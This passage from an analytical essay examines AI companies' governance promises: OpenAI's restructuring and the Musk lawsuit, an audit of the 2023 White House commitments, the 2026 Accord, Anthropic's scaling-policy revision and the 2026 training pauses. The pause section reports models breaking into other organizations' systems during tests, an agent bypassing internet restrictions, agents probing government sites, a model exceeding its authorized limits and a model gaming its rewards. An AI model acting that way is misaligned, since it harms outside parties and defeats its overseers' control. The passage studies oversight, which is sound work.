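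That reason explains some of the changes better than others. Microsoft put in more than $13 billion over the years, much of it while OpenAI still capped profits, so the cap did not stop OpenAI from raising the amount it first thought necessary. The evidence is better for larger sums. SiliconANGLE's *Newly completed OpenAI restructuring gives Microsoft $135B stake* (2025) cites press reports that a $22.5 billion investment from SoftBank depended on the restructuring. Altman also argued that a cap made sense when one company might dominate AGI but not when many were competing. His argument addresses the fear that a single company would collect most of the world's wealth, but not OpenAI's other reason for the cap, the temptation to deploy something dangerous for profit, which competition makes stronger.

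The plan to end the nonprofit's control is the hardest to defend as necessary. OpenAI dropped it when two state officials objected, and investors still put money in, valuing the company at $852 billion by the spring of 2026. Either the mission had never required ending the nonprofit's control, or investors tolerated that control because the events of 2023 had convinced them that the nonprofit would not dare to use it.

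OpenAI's defence also assumes that OpenAI must be the one to build AGI. Under its Charter, however, the mission is also fulfilled if OpenAI's work helps others to build AGI safely. The Charter also states that OpenAI needs to be at the cutting edge to have any influence, which is a fair argument for staying in the race. But an organization that put its mission first would at least compare building AGI itself with helping others to build it safely, and OpenAI's public explanations of 2024 and 2025 discuss only how to raise more capital.

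It has become unclear whether OpenAI still promises to help a safer rival. Altman (2026) left that promise out of the five principles he listed in *Our principles* in April, though he expected periods of working with other developers to solve safety problems before going further. Euronews (2026) concluded that OpenAI would no longer step aside. Yet the Charter, which contains the promise, was still on OpenAI's website in June, California requires the company to publish it, and Delaware requires the company to follow its principles. Altman's April post promised openness about "when, how, and why our operating principles change", but did not say whether the old promise still held. The day after that post, according to Willison, the clause that would have ended Microsoft's rights once AGI was reached also appeared to lapse.

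### Musk v. Altman

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it about $38 million, thinks its leaders took a charity for themselves. In 2024 he sued OpenAI, Altman, Brockman and Microsoft. His main claim was breach of charitable trust. Someone who accepts money for a particular charitable purpose may hold it in trust, in which case they cannot legally use it for anything else. Goldman (2026) explains in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* that the court would have had to decide whether the founders' dealings with Musk created such a trust and, if so, whether Altman and Brockman broke it.

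Musk's lawyer compared OpenAI to a museum whose gift shop had taken over and sold the Picassos. OpenAI answered that it had never promised to remain a nonprofit forever. It also said that Musk had wanted a for-profit company in 2017, provided he controlled it, and that he sued only after founding a competitor, xAI.

The most revealing document was Brockman's private journal. In November 2017 he wrote that OpenAI could not credibly claim to be committed to a nonprofit structure if it became a benefit corporation a few months later. In another entry he called it "morally bankrupt" to start a for-profit and cut Musk out, according to the Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). These entries are better evidence than the founders' testimony because Brockman wrote them privately, long before any lawsuit. They show that he saw a conflict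 between OpenAI's public position and its plans more than a year before it announced a for-profit arm.

They don't show why he went ahead. Either a founder who wanted to be rich or one who thought the mission would fail without investors could have written them. Brockman disclosed at the trial that his stake is now worth about $30 billion, but he could hardly have counted on that in 2017. Altman testified that the founders did not want any one person to control AGI, which would explain why they refused Musk. He also admitted under cross-examination that he had "told the occasional lie", and five witnesses called him dishonest. That testimony somewhat supports the directors who dismissed him, but it does little to show whether OpenAI held Musk's money in trust.

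On 18 May 2026, after deliberating for less than two hours, all nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late, so they never reached these questions. Their verdict was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it the same day and dismissed the claims. The law allowed three years for a claim of breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, according to The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*. For the first claim, that meant any harm had to have occurred after August 2021. Musk argued that the breach was complete only in 2023, when a $10 billion investment by Microsoft removed the caps on profit. OpenAI pointed out that it had announced the for-profit company in 2019. In May 2025, it was still describing its capped-profit structure as current.

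Both sides overstated what the verdict meant. OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, said the jurors had found that Musk's stories were "not facts", although they had ruled only on timing. Musk wrote that there was "no question" that Altman and Brockman had stolen a charity, but no court has found that they did.

Time limits on lawsuits make it hard to enforce a promise that an organization gives up in stages. A donor who sued in 2019 would have struggled to prove a breach, because the nonprofit still controlled the company and had capped its investors' profits. By the time the caps were gone, a court could say that the donor should have sued years earlier. Murray and Andhov think the case shows how hard it is to rely on private individuals to enforce a nonprofit's duties. The attorneys general are better placed to do so, but California's declined to join Musk's suit and chose to negotiate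 conditions instead.

Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region. Gonzalez Rogers suggested that he would struggle, because appeals courts are reluctant to disturb a jury's findings of fact and she saw "a substantial amount of evidence" for this jury's finding. In July, International Business Times Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* reported on a different appeal, over xAI's claim that OpenAI had stolen trade secrets.

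### Public shareholders and Anthropic's trust

The verdict removed an obstacle to listing OpenAI on the stock market. By June 2026 the company had filed confidentially for a listing but had not decided when to go ahead, Wehner (2026) reported in *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*. In September Altman ruled out a listing that year on safety grounds, saying that even a 10 percent risk of human extinction by the end of the decade was "unacceptable", according to The Standard's *Anthropic's potential mega IPO joins ranks of world's biggest listings*. He may have meant it, but OpenAI lost little by waiting. It was raising private money at a valuation of more than $1.4 trillion, and in June it had said that some of its plans would be easier to carry out as a private company. In November Brockman said he thought OpenAI would be ready to list in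 2027, according to the Russian trade site Sostav's *OpenAI будет готова к выходу на IPO в 2027 году*.

Anthropic has tried to solve the same problem with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which it announced in 2023. The trustees own no shares for their own profit, but they hold a special class of stock that lets them choose some of Anthropic's directors, and under the original plan that number grows to a majority. Unlike the OpenAI Foundation's directors, they do not sit on the company's board, so they are freer to disagree with it. But they have no more control over the staff, computers or money than OpenAI's board had in 2023, and a large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust's terms without their consent. They have not faced a public revolt like the one over Altman. In October 2026 Anthropic filed for a listing that could value it at $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion, according to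 KJZZ's *AI giant Anthropic files for an IPO that could break records* (2026). If the trustees ever chose directors who gave up a lot of profit for safety, they would have to defend that choice to far more investors than OpenAI's board faced.

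## The 2023 White House commitments and how far companies kept them

Google and OpenAI each wrote promises of their own, but in July 2023 they also signed a common list at the White House with Amazon, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta and Microsoft. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined in September, and Apple in July 2024. Because all sixteen companies made nearly the same promises, outsiders can compare how well each one kept them.

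The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) groups eight commitments under three headings. On safety, the companies would test their systems before release, partly through independent experts, and share information about risks with each other, governments and researchers. On security, they would protect unreleased model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and help outsiders find and report flaws. To earn public trust, they would mark AI-generated content, publish their systems' capabilities and limitations, study risks to society such as bias, and build AI to help address problems such as cancer and climate change.

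The commitments were narrower than they seemed. The July version applied only to models more powerful overall than any then released, including GPT-4, and the September version only to models more powerful than the signing company's current best. The companies agreed to keep the commitments until regulations on the same subjects came into force. In September the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) called them a "bridge to government action". President Trump later rescinded the executive order on AI that followed, but nobody withdrew the commitments, so the companies still had a promise to keep after the Biden administration ended.

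### An audit of sixteen companies

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared the promises with what the companies had published about their conduct. It divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken from the commitments' own words. For example, the commitment on risks to society became four questions: whether the company empowers its trust and safety teams, advances safety research, advances privacy and protects children. The wording was often too vague to apply directly, so the researchers wrote a test for each indicator. A company passed on trust and safety if its documents identified such a team and indicated that the team had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks.

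The researchers counted only evidence that the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024, such as blog posts, research papers and policies, and ignored leaks, press reports and outside analyses. If an indicator concerned a particular model, they examined the company's leading one. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 363, or 76 percent. The paper calls this substantial agreement, but two people answering yes-or-no questions at random would agree about half the time, so the scores depended a good deal on judgement. The whole team settled the disagreements.

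The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic (80), Google (77), Microsoft (73), and Amazon and Meta (67 each). None of the others scored above 53, and Apple came last with 13.

| Commitment | Indicators | Average score | Companies scoring zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated content | 4 | 92% | 1 |
| Public reporting | 7 | 64% | 0 |
| Research on risks to society | 4 | 55% | 0 |
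| Sharing information about risks | 4 | 53% | 0 |
| AI for society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% | 5 |
| Testing for dangerous behaviour | 3 | 35% | 6 |
| Outside reporting of flaws | 2 | 34% | 8 |
| Security of model weights | 3 | 17% or 23% | 11 or 10 |

The last row has two sets of figures only because Palantir scores zero in the paper's text but full marks in a chart. Security of model weights has the lowest average in both sets.

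The high score for marking content is misleading. Eight of the sixteen companies received all 4 points for this commitment because they made no models that produce audio or images and so had nothing to mark. That is as many points as Apple earned on the entire 30-point test. The scoring was also generous to Meta, which received the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organizations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

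### What companies keep to themselves

A company that acted without disclosing it would have scored the same as one that did nothing. This matters most for model weights, since a company that protects them well has good reason not to describe its defences. Wang and colleagues acknowledge the problem, but point out that at least one company met each indicator, so companies can disclose something about their security without revealing too much. Secrecy is a weaker excuse for low scores on outside reporting, where half the companies scored zero, because a company that offers rewards for finding flaws needs outsiders to know about the offer.

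The method can also make companies look better than they are. Because the researchers accepted companies' published descriptions as evidence, a company could earn a point by describing a safeguard it rarely used. Press reports of a broken promise could not lower its score.

The results on public reporting are more informative because the companies had promised to publish, so silence counted as a failure. All sixteen described what their models could do, but only five (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) published safety evaluations that met the test. Even OpenAI, the top scorer, failed the indicator on reporting limitations. This pattern fits the interest-and-power view, since companies more often published what helps sell their models than what might put customers off. Some of the other eleven may have thought their models were too weak to need much testing, but they had still signed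 the commitment.

A survey of the companies gave roughly similar results. A year after the first signing, the journalist Melissa Heikkilä asked the seven original companies what they had done, and all but Inflection replied. According to Wang and colleagues, she found evidence of progress on testing, watermarking and safety research, but less on sharing information, outside reporting and public reporting. The companies could describe work they had not publicized, so the results suggest that secrecy does not explain all the low scores. But their answers were brief and self-reported.

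### Whether the pledge changed anything

The seven companies that signed in July 2023 scored an average of 69 percent, while the eight that signed in September averaged 45 percent. Both groups had more than 15 months before the scoring, so the first group's two-month head start can hardly explain the gap. Wang and colleagues suggest that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better.

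The scores support that explanation. The six highest-scoring companies are the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety. They are also the whole July group except Inflection, which scored 37 percent, below the September average. High scores therefore seem to be linked less to signing early than to being a large developer of leading models, which usually has a safety staff and publishes research. Inflection is an imperfect comparison, because Microsoft hired away much of its staff in early 2024.

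The pledge may still have had some effect. Four of the signatories founded the Forum in the same month as the first signing, and the commitments called on companies to set up or join such a body. OpenAI and Anthropic also agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute, a government body, access to their models for testing. Either step might have happened without the pledge. The study can't show whether it would have, because it has no scores from before July 2023 or from similar companies that never signed.

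xAI and the French developer Mistral would have been useful comparisons. Neither signed the White House list, but both were among sixteen companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, along with Zhipu of China, G42 of the United Arab Emirates, and Naver and Samsung of South Korea. These companies promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, explaining which risks they would consider intolerable. Anthropic's scaling policy was already a document of this kind. A deadline and a named document make a promise much easier to check than "advance privacy", and it was clear by the Paris summit that some signatories had missed the deadline.

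### The Business Roundtable's pledge

In 2019 the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives of large American companies, made a broader promise, which researchers have had longer to study. It declared that its members would "deliver value to all" their stakeholders, meaning customers, employees, suppliers and communities as well as shareholders. The statement represented 181 corporations, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Big Business puts the shareholder value myth in the grave* (2019). Fortune (2021) reported that the economist Luigi Zingales called it a "marketing ploy with no real bite".

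Two Harvard legal scholars, Lucian Bebchuk and Roberto Tallarita, asked who at each company had approved the decision to sign. Of the 48 companies that replied, only one said its board had approved it. In *‘Stakeholder’ Capitalism Seems Mostly for Show* (2020), they argued that chief executives who meant to change their companies' purpose would at least have consulted their boards. On French's account of corporate decisions, it is doubtful that a promise made only by a chief executive counts as the company's promise.

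Later, Bebchuk and Tallarita (2022), in *Will Corporations Deliver Value to All Stakeholders?*, looked for changes in the companies' own documents. Many signatories had updated their governance guidelines by the end of 2020, but the changes generally did not improve the position of stakeholders, and most signatories kept language that put shareholders first. When shareholders filed more than forty proposals about carrying out the statement, most of the companies that received them said that signing required no changes, and none accepted that it did. The companies also continued to tie directors' pay to the share price.

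Defenders of the companies can reply that firms which already treated stakeholders well had nothing to change. If so, the pledge honestly described their existing conduct but was of little use to anyone hoping for better. Researchers disagree about whether the signatories had been treating stakeholders well.

*Do Socially Responsible Firms Walk the Talk?* (Raghunandan and Rajgopal, 2024) found that signatories broke environmental and labour rules more often than other companies in the same industries, paid more in penalties and spent more on lobbying. Dammann and Lawrence (2024) found that signatories had better scores for their treatment of employees, communities and the environment, both when they signed and afterwards. Signatories were also slightly more likely than other public companies to leave Russia after it invaded Ukraine in 2022.

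The two studies can both be right, because they measure different things. Penalties record violations that officials found, while scores like those Dammann and Lawrence used depend largely on what companies report about themselves. A company with good policies and poor compliance could therefore score well and still be penalised often. The withdrawals from Russia are better evidence of conduct, since leaving could be expensive, but the difference was small and companies also faced sanctions and public pressure. Neither study shows that signing improved companies' behaviour.

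### When a promise becomes a duty

Courts rarely enforce a promise that a company made to a president without receiving anything in return. The Federal Trade Commission can act if a company misleads consumers by breaking a public promise, but it must first establish what the company promised, and several of the White House commitments are too vague for it to do so.

California's SB 53 makes part of a company's own safety policy enforceable. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using over 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. They decide most of what it contains, but they break the law if they don't follow it or if they make a materially false statement about following it. A company that makes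 a significant change to its framework must publish the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days. A similar rule for Google's AI Principles would have required Google to explain why it dropped its ban on weapons.

Only California's attorney general can seek the civil penalties, which go up to $1 million per violation. Members of the public cannot sue for a breach, though employees can sue if the company retaliates against them for warning about a catastrophic risk. A million dollars is little to a company worth hundreds of billions, so bad publicity may deter it more than the fine. The law also gives cautious companies a reason to promise less in their frameworks, so that they have fewer commitments they could breach. Illinois' SB 315 also aims to turn promises about frontier AI into legal duties.

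The European Union sets developers' duties by law. Since August 2025, its AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to document the models and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft and attack. A company can show that it complies by following a voluntary code of practice. Meta refused to sign the code and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, but the law still binds both companies.

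Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents, test models, order a model off the market and impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with $20 billion in yearly sales could be fined up to $600 million. The Commission can also examine security measures in confidence, so a company can show that it guards its weights without publishing how. That answers the main objection to judging companies by public evidence. These powers are new, so there is little experience of how firmly the Commission will use them.

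### The White House Accord of 2026

On 29 September 2026, a year after Newsom signed SB 53, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI). Amazon and Microsoft, which had signed the first list of commitments in 2023, did not sign. Trump told reporters that the companies were "going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*).

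The Accord has four layers of oversight. Each company should monitor its models during training and use, including for signs of unintended access to computer systems. An internal team and an independent auditor or evaluator should each check that these controls work and report to an independent committee of the board. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* links the wording on computer access to recent incidents in which models at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached beyond their test environments. The Accord creates no new legal requirements, although Trump called it morally binding. The Accord says that writing the measures into law may eventually make sense.

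The Accord's promises are more specific than those of 2023. It is easier to check whether a company has hired an auditor than whether it has advanced privacy, and the Accord covers only companies that train or deploy frontier models. But the auditors report to the company's own directors, and none of the four layers requires a report to the public. As Kumari points out in *US AI accord*, there is also no common auditor or testing method, so each company could choose a lenient one.

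By early December the main public result was a timetable. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reported that the companies met administration officials on 3 December and agreed to form their internal teams and hire external auditors by the end of the month. They also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. By the same date they would "aim to have" their board committees meet to review compliance, which is weaker than promising that the committees will meet. TNOnline's *gigantes de IA definem prazos para implementar acordo de segurança* reported that the companies will coordinate the work through the Frontier Model Forum. The industry's own association will therefore help shape the standards.

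The government has not claimed any power to punish a company that misses these dates. California might be able to act if a signatory writes its new controls into the safety framework that SB 53 requires it to publish, because the company must then follow them and the state's attorney general can sue if it does not. A company that leaves the controls out avoids that risk.

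## Promises to pause AI development, and the pauses of 2026

In September 2023, two months after signing the White House list, Anthropic promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy to stop making its models more capable whenever its safety measures fell behind. This promise could constrain the company far more than the list could. According to Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the policy was the first of its kind published by any company, and eleven other companies have since adopted similar ones. Anthropic dropped the promise in February 2026, but that summer both it and OpenAI halted some of their training.

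### The promise of 2023

Anthropic (2023) modelled its policy on the safety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. It placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2), for models that showed early signs of dangerous abilities but were unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic used "catastrophe" to mean something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An ASL-3 model would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, such as by helping someone make a biological weapon, or would show early signs of being able to copy itself and keep running without human help. Anthropic promised to have ASL-3 security in place before training such a model, and further safeguards before releasing one.

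Anthropic would test a model for warning signs each time its effective computing power, which also counts better training methods, grew fourfold. It aimed to design the tests to raise the alarm while the model was still about a factor of six below the dangerous level, so that a model that narrowly passed one test would still be below that level at the next. If a test raised the alarm before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would pause training and check whether the alarm was false. If it was real, training would resume only once the safeguards were in place. The company also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

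Later that year, Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* described the commitment to pause as perhaps the policy's "most notable aspect". The original policy allowed one large exception, for an "extreme emergency" such as a rogue state racing recklessly towards disaster. In October 2024 Anthropic widened the exception so that it could lower its safeguards if any competitor was about to pass a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards. That exception appeared in a footnote, while the summary of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. Williams and Freund think that many people took the pledge to be binding and that Anthropic failed to correct them.

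### The revision of February 2026

Version 3.0 removed the general pledge and replaced it with narrower promises that depend on what competitors do.

| | Version 1.0, September 2023 | Version 3.0, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| If safeguards fall behind | "we commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" | Anthropic will delay a highly capable model if it is clearly ahead, "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead", or if all competitors building such models have strong safeguards |
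| Rivals' dangerous models | Their existence "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to" pose a catastrophic risk | "what matters is the risk to the ecosystem as a whole" |
| Safeguards for future models | Anthropic will define each new level's tests before training models at the level below | Anthropic recommends safeguards for the whole industry but "cannot commit to following them unilaterally" |
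| Reports to the public | Test results after a model's release, where possible | A report on overall risk every three to six months, and a public list of non-binding safety goals |

Anthropic's main reason was competition. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. In the accompanying announcement, Anthropic (2026) added that its thresholds had proved hard to apply. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models are available before such trials finish. Anthropic had hoped that reaching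 a threshold would persuade governments to act, but it now thought that ambiguous evidence would persuade few people, especially in a political climate hostile to regulation.

Some of the later safeguards might also be impossible for one company to achieve alone. Anthropic cited a report by RAND, a research organization, which judged that security against the most capable state hackers was not currently achievable and would probably need help from national security agencies. Williams and Freund also report the argument that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason to deny that a model had reached a threshold, because admitting it could trigger a ruinous pause. A company may be more honest about its model's risks if it can report them without having to stop work.

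The argument from competition has a difficulty, which is that Anthropic could have foreseen the competition in 2023. It already had competitors, and in its first policy it refused to treat their dangerous models as an excuse for its own. It also conceded in 2026 that it had not yet faced the situation it feared, in which it would pause while others raced ahead. It had introduced the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 at what it considered a reasonable cost, and it expected the next ones to cost much more. Anthropic therefore gave up the promise before keeping it had required a large sacrifice, which is roughly what the interest-and-power view predicts.

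Anthropic was more open about revising its pledge than Google was about its weapons pledge. It published both versions and explained why it had changed its mind. It also kept its existing safeguards, and the original policy allowed the board to make changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. But people had relied on the pledge mainly to hold when it became inconvenient, and it gave them little protection because Anthropic could revise it before then.

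Williams and Freund were critical at first but later saw the revision more favourably. They thought that dropping the pledge made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because releasing one would no longer look like a broken promise. They also feared that other companies would weaken their own policies without offering more transparency in return. They suggested that Anthropic could have made easier promises that did not depend on competitors, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval for releasing models above a certain capability. But they had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they preferred an honest policy to a pledge the company would not keep. Anthropic had revised the policy four more times by 8 July.

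### What the companies halted

In July 2026, OpenAI and then Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other organizations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests. OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI also had early evidence that an unreleased model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" cybersecurity level in the company's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. That level covers models that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human direction.

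Most of the halts affected reinforcement learning (RL), a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. Developers call the settings for these tasks "environments".

| Company | What it stopped | For how long | Stated or reported trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Running frontier models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools with internet access | From July; it restored work case by case, and much of the work on Astra was still stopped on 18 August | The attack on Hugging Face |
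| OpenAI | RL training of its latest models intended for release | Two weeks, announced on 18 August | The attack, and the evidence about Astra |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned RL run | Until 28 August | The need to test its safeguards first |
| Anthropic | Outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and, briefly, internal ones | It had resumed both by 31 August | Its own models' unauthorized actions |
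| Anthropic | Higher-risk RL environments for unreleased models | Several weeks; some were still paused on 31 August | The same incidents |
| OpenAI | Other training, testing and running of its most capable models with tools | From about 25 September, until it had further safeguards | An agent that got round internet restrictions, or earlier probing of government websites |
| OpenAI | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved, according to a report of 28 September | The model did not reliably stay within its authorized limits |

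OpenAI described its summer halts in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and *Path to Astra* (2026). On 20 July, *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explained that OpenAI had also suspended internal access to a model trained for long tasks after finding kinds of failure that its earlier tests had missed. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives the scope of the company's pauses but not their exact starting dates.

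The evidence for the last two rows comes from the press. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) traced the September halt to an incident on 20 September. The Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (2026) linked it to the probing of American government websites over the summer. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) relayed the Wall Street Journal's report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Four weeks earlier, OpenAI had called Astra its most aligned model yet, partly because it was much better than its predecessor at staying within its authorized limits. If the report is right, OpenAI could not count on the next version to keep that improvement.

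The August halts were much smaller than the pause Anthropic had promised in 2023. OpenAI continued smaller-scale training under stricter controls, and on 1 September it said it would release Astra soon, with limited access to its most advanced hacking abilities. Anthropic stopped particular environments and tests, not all work on more capable models. Both companies restarted most of the work within weeks, so these episodes are weak evidence of whether either would accept a pause long enough to lose its place in the market.

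The 2026 pauses also show that a written pledge does not reliably predict whether a company will stop. OpenAI was acting partly under a policy still in force, since its framework requires stronger safeguards during development for a model at the Critical level. Anthropic had dropped its general pledge and did not say that its policy required its August pauses. In mid-August it insisted that its safety measures were good enough for it not to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Its pauses lasted several weeks and had largely ended by 31 August, so some were probably under way when it said this.

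### What moved them

Concern about danger explains which work the companies paused better than any other motive does. OpenAI first halted work in which a model could run code or reach the internet, and it restarted safety research before other work. Its new monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the activity it monitors. OpenAI said that securing its research systems had brought "great cost and delays", though it gave no total. Anthropic told Axios that it needed time to install real-time monitoring and strengthen the sealed environments in which its models run (*Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026).

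Anthropic's conduct before the incidents is better evidence of its motives, because it had less to gain from publicity. In February it discarded three days of Mythos Preview's training after the model began to game its rewards. In April it froze changes to its main RL environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10 percent of them. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. The company seems to have taken these problems seriously before outsiders were pressing it to. But customers don't want a model that cheats on its tasks, so the repairs also improved the product.

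Fear of legal liability would have led the companies to stop much the same work. Breaking into another organization's computers can lead to lawsuits and prosecutions, and a second attack after a known first one would be harder to excuse. On 30 September a Federal Trade Commission official confirmed an industry-wide investigation, according to Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). The companies' statements do not mention legal risk, but companies rarely discuss it in public. Liability for break-ins explains Anthropic's April freeze less well, because the company began looking for such incidents only in July, after OpenAI's disclosure.

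The evidence on regulation is mixed. OpenAI voluntarily told the White House that it planned to delay Astra, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). In its policy newsletter, OpenAI called for California's SB 53 to require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing. OpenAI was already building such monitoring, so the change would cost it little extra and might burden competitors more, but a company that believed in the safeguard would want the same law. If the framework that OpenAI publishes under SB 53 includes its rules for Critical models, ignoring those rules could have been illegal, so its restraint over Astra was not entirely voluntary.

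Staff at both companies may have pressed for a halt in private, but there is little public evidence that they did. By the end of August, many Anthropic employees, including some senior leaders, had signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter calling for greater coordination on the speed of development. The letter shows support within the company for slowing down, but it doesn't show that staff forced the pauses, because it asked for coordination between companies rather than for one company to halt some of its own work.

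A coming share sale could make a company more or less likely to pause. Both companies were preparing to list on the stock market, and delays to new models threaten the growth that investors pay for. But another break-in just before a listing could do more damage than a two-week delay. After the pauses, Altman ruled out a listing in 2026, while Anthropic filed for one in October.

The August pauses were probably in both companies' interest over three years, so they are weak evidence of a moral motive, even if the people who ordered them were mainly worried about harm. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra was probably the bigger sacrifice, since OpenAI gave up a planned release while competitors kept selling their models. But a model that exceeds its authority is hard to sell to businesses, and OpenAI had just suffered the consequences of such behaviour.

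### The call to slow down together

Anthropic distinguishes two kinds of pacing. A company can put safety before speed in its own decisions, or the whole field can agree on rules that stop competitors from cutting corners to keep up. On 31 August, Anthropic said the world would benefit if the industry adopted a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism" for the second kind as soon as possible.

Amodei (2026) took this further on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that developers let independent evaluators work inside their companies, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that governments cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to letting evaluators in whether or not others did. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026) reported that Altman agreed and promised that OpenAI would match the commitment on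 evaluators, which outsiders could check. Musk posted "Dario is right", which did not commit him to anything.

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. According to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026), he noted that Meta had delayed one of its own models. His example supports leaving each company to judge its own risks, an approach that works only if every company near the frontier judges them well.

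President Trump rejected new limits. He said the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", according to Axios' *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only 'guardrail' AI needs* (2026). Later that month he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", the Associated Press reported in *Trump vows to never ‘stifle’ AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026). His refusal mattered because Amodei's later steps depend on governments, or at least on their permission.

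### Why a firm may want a rule for everyone but not bind itself

A firm can sincerely want every developer to slow down and still refuse to slow down alone, as in the earlier example of two firms that would both rather pause. A rule that binds everyone would let the firm stop without losing its place in the market.

Anthropic's policy of February 2026 makes conditional promises to delay "highly capable" models, which it defines for now as models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Anthropic will delay such a model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, has contained the catastrophic risk, and its own safeguards are weaker than theirs.

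The most likely situation may lie between those two. Suppose three companies are close together, and Anthropic and one other have good safeguards but the third does not. Anthropic then has no clear lead and can't say that all its competitors are careful, so neither promise applies. One careless competitor is enough to free Anthropic from any duty to delay, and Anthropic itself judges the evidence. It could still choose to delay, as it did in August.

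Conditional promises also do little if everyone waits for someone else. If one firm promises to stop once its competitor has stopped, and the competitor promises the same, both can keep their promises without ever stopping. Someone has to set a common date and check that each firm complies. The firms may not be free to do this themselves, because agreements between competitors to limit output can break competition law. That is probably why Anthropic asked for a mechanism that was "lawful" as well as verifiable. A government could set the date, order inspections and punish cheating.

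A less generous explanation is that a firm can win praise by supporting a rule it expects no government to pass, and Trump's response made such a rule unlikely in the United States. Williams and Freund had already argued that, by Anthropic's own logic, the company should be pressing harder for regulation. Amodei's essay answers part of that criticism, but what a firm does while it waits for regulation is a better test. Independent evaluators inside several companies could help show whether each had really stopped, making it less risky for any of them to stop first. The White House Accord does not go that far, and its December timetable sets no limit on the pace of development.

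## Microsoft's decision to cut off an Israeli military unit

Google and Anthropic each gave up a promise by rewriting it. Microsoft kept its rule against mass surveillance and enforced it against a military customer in September 2025, seven weeks after journalists described in detail what the customer was doing.

### The archive on Azure

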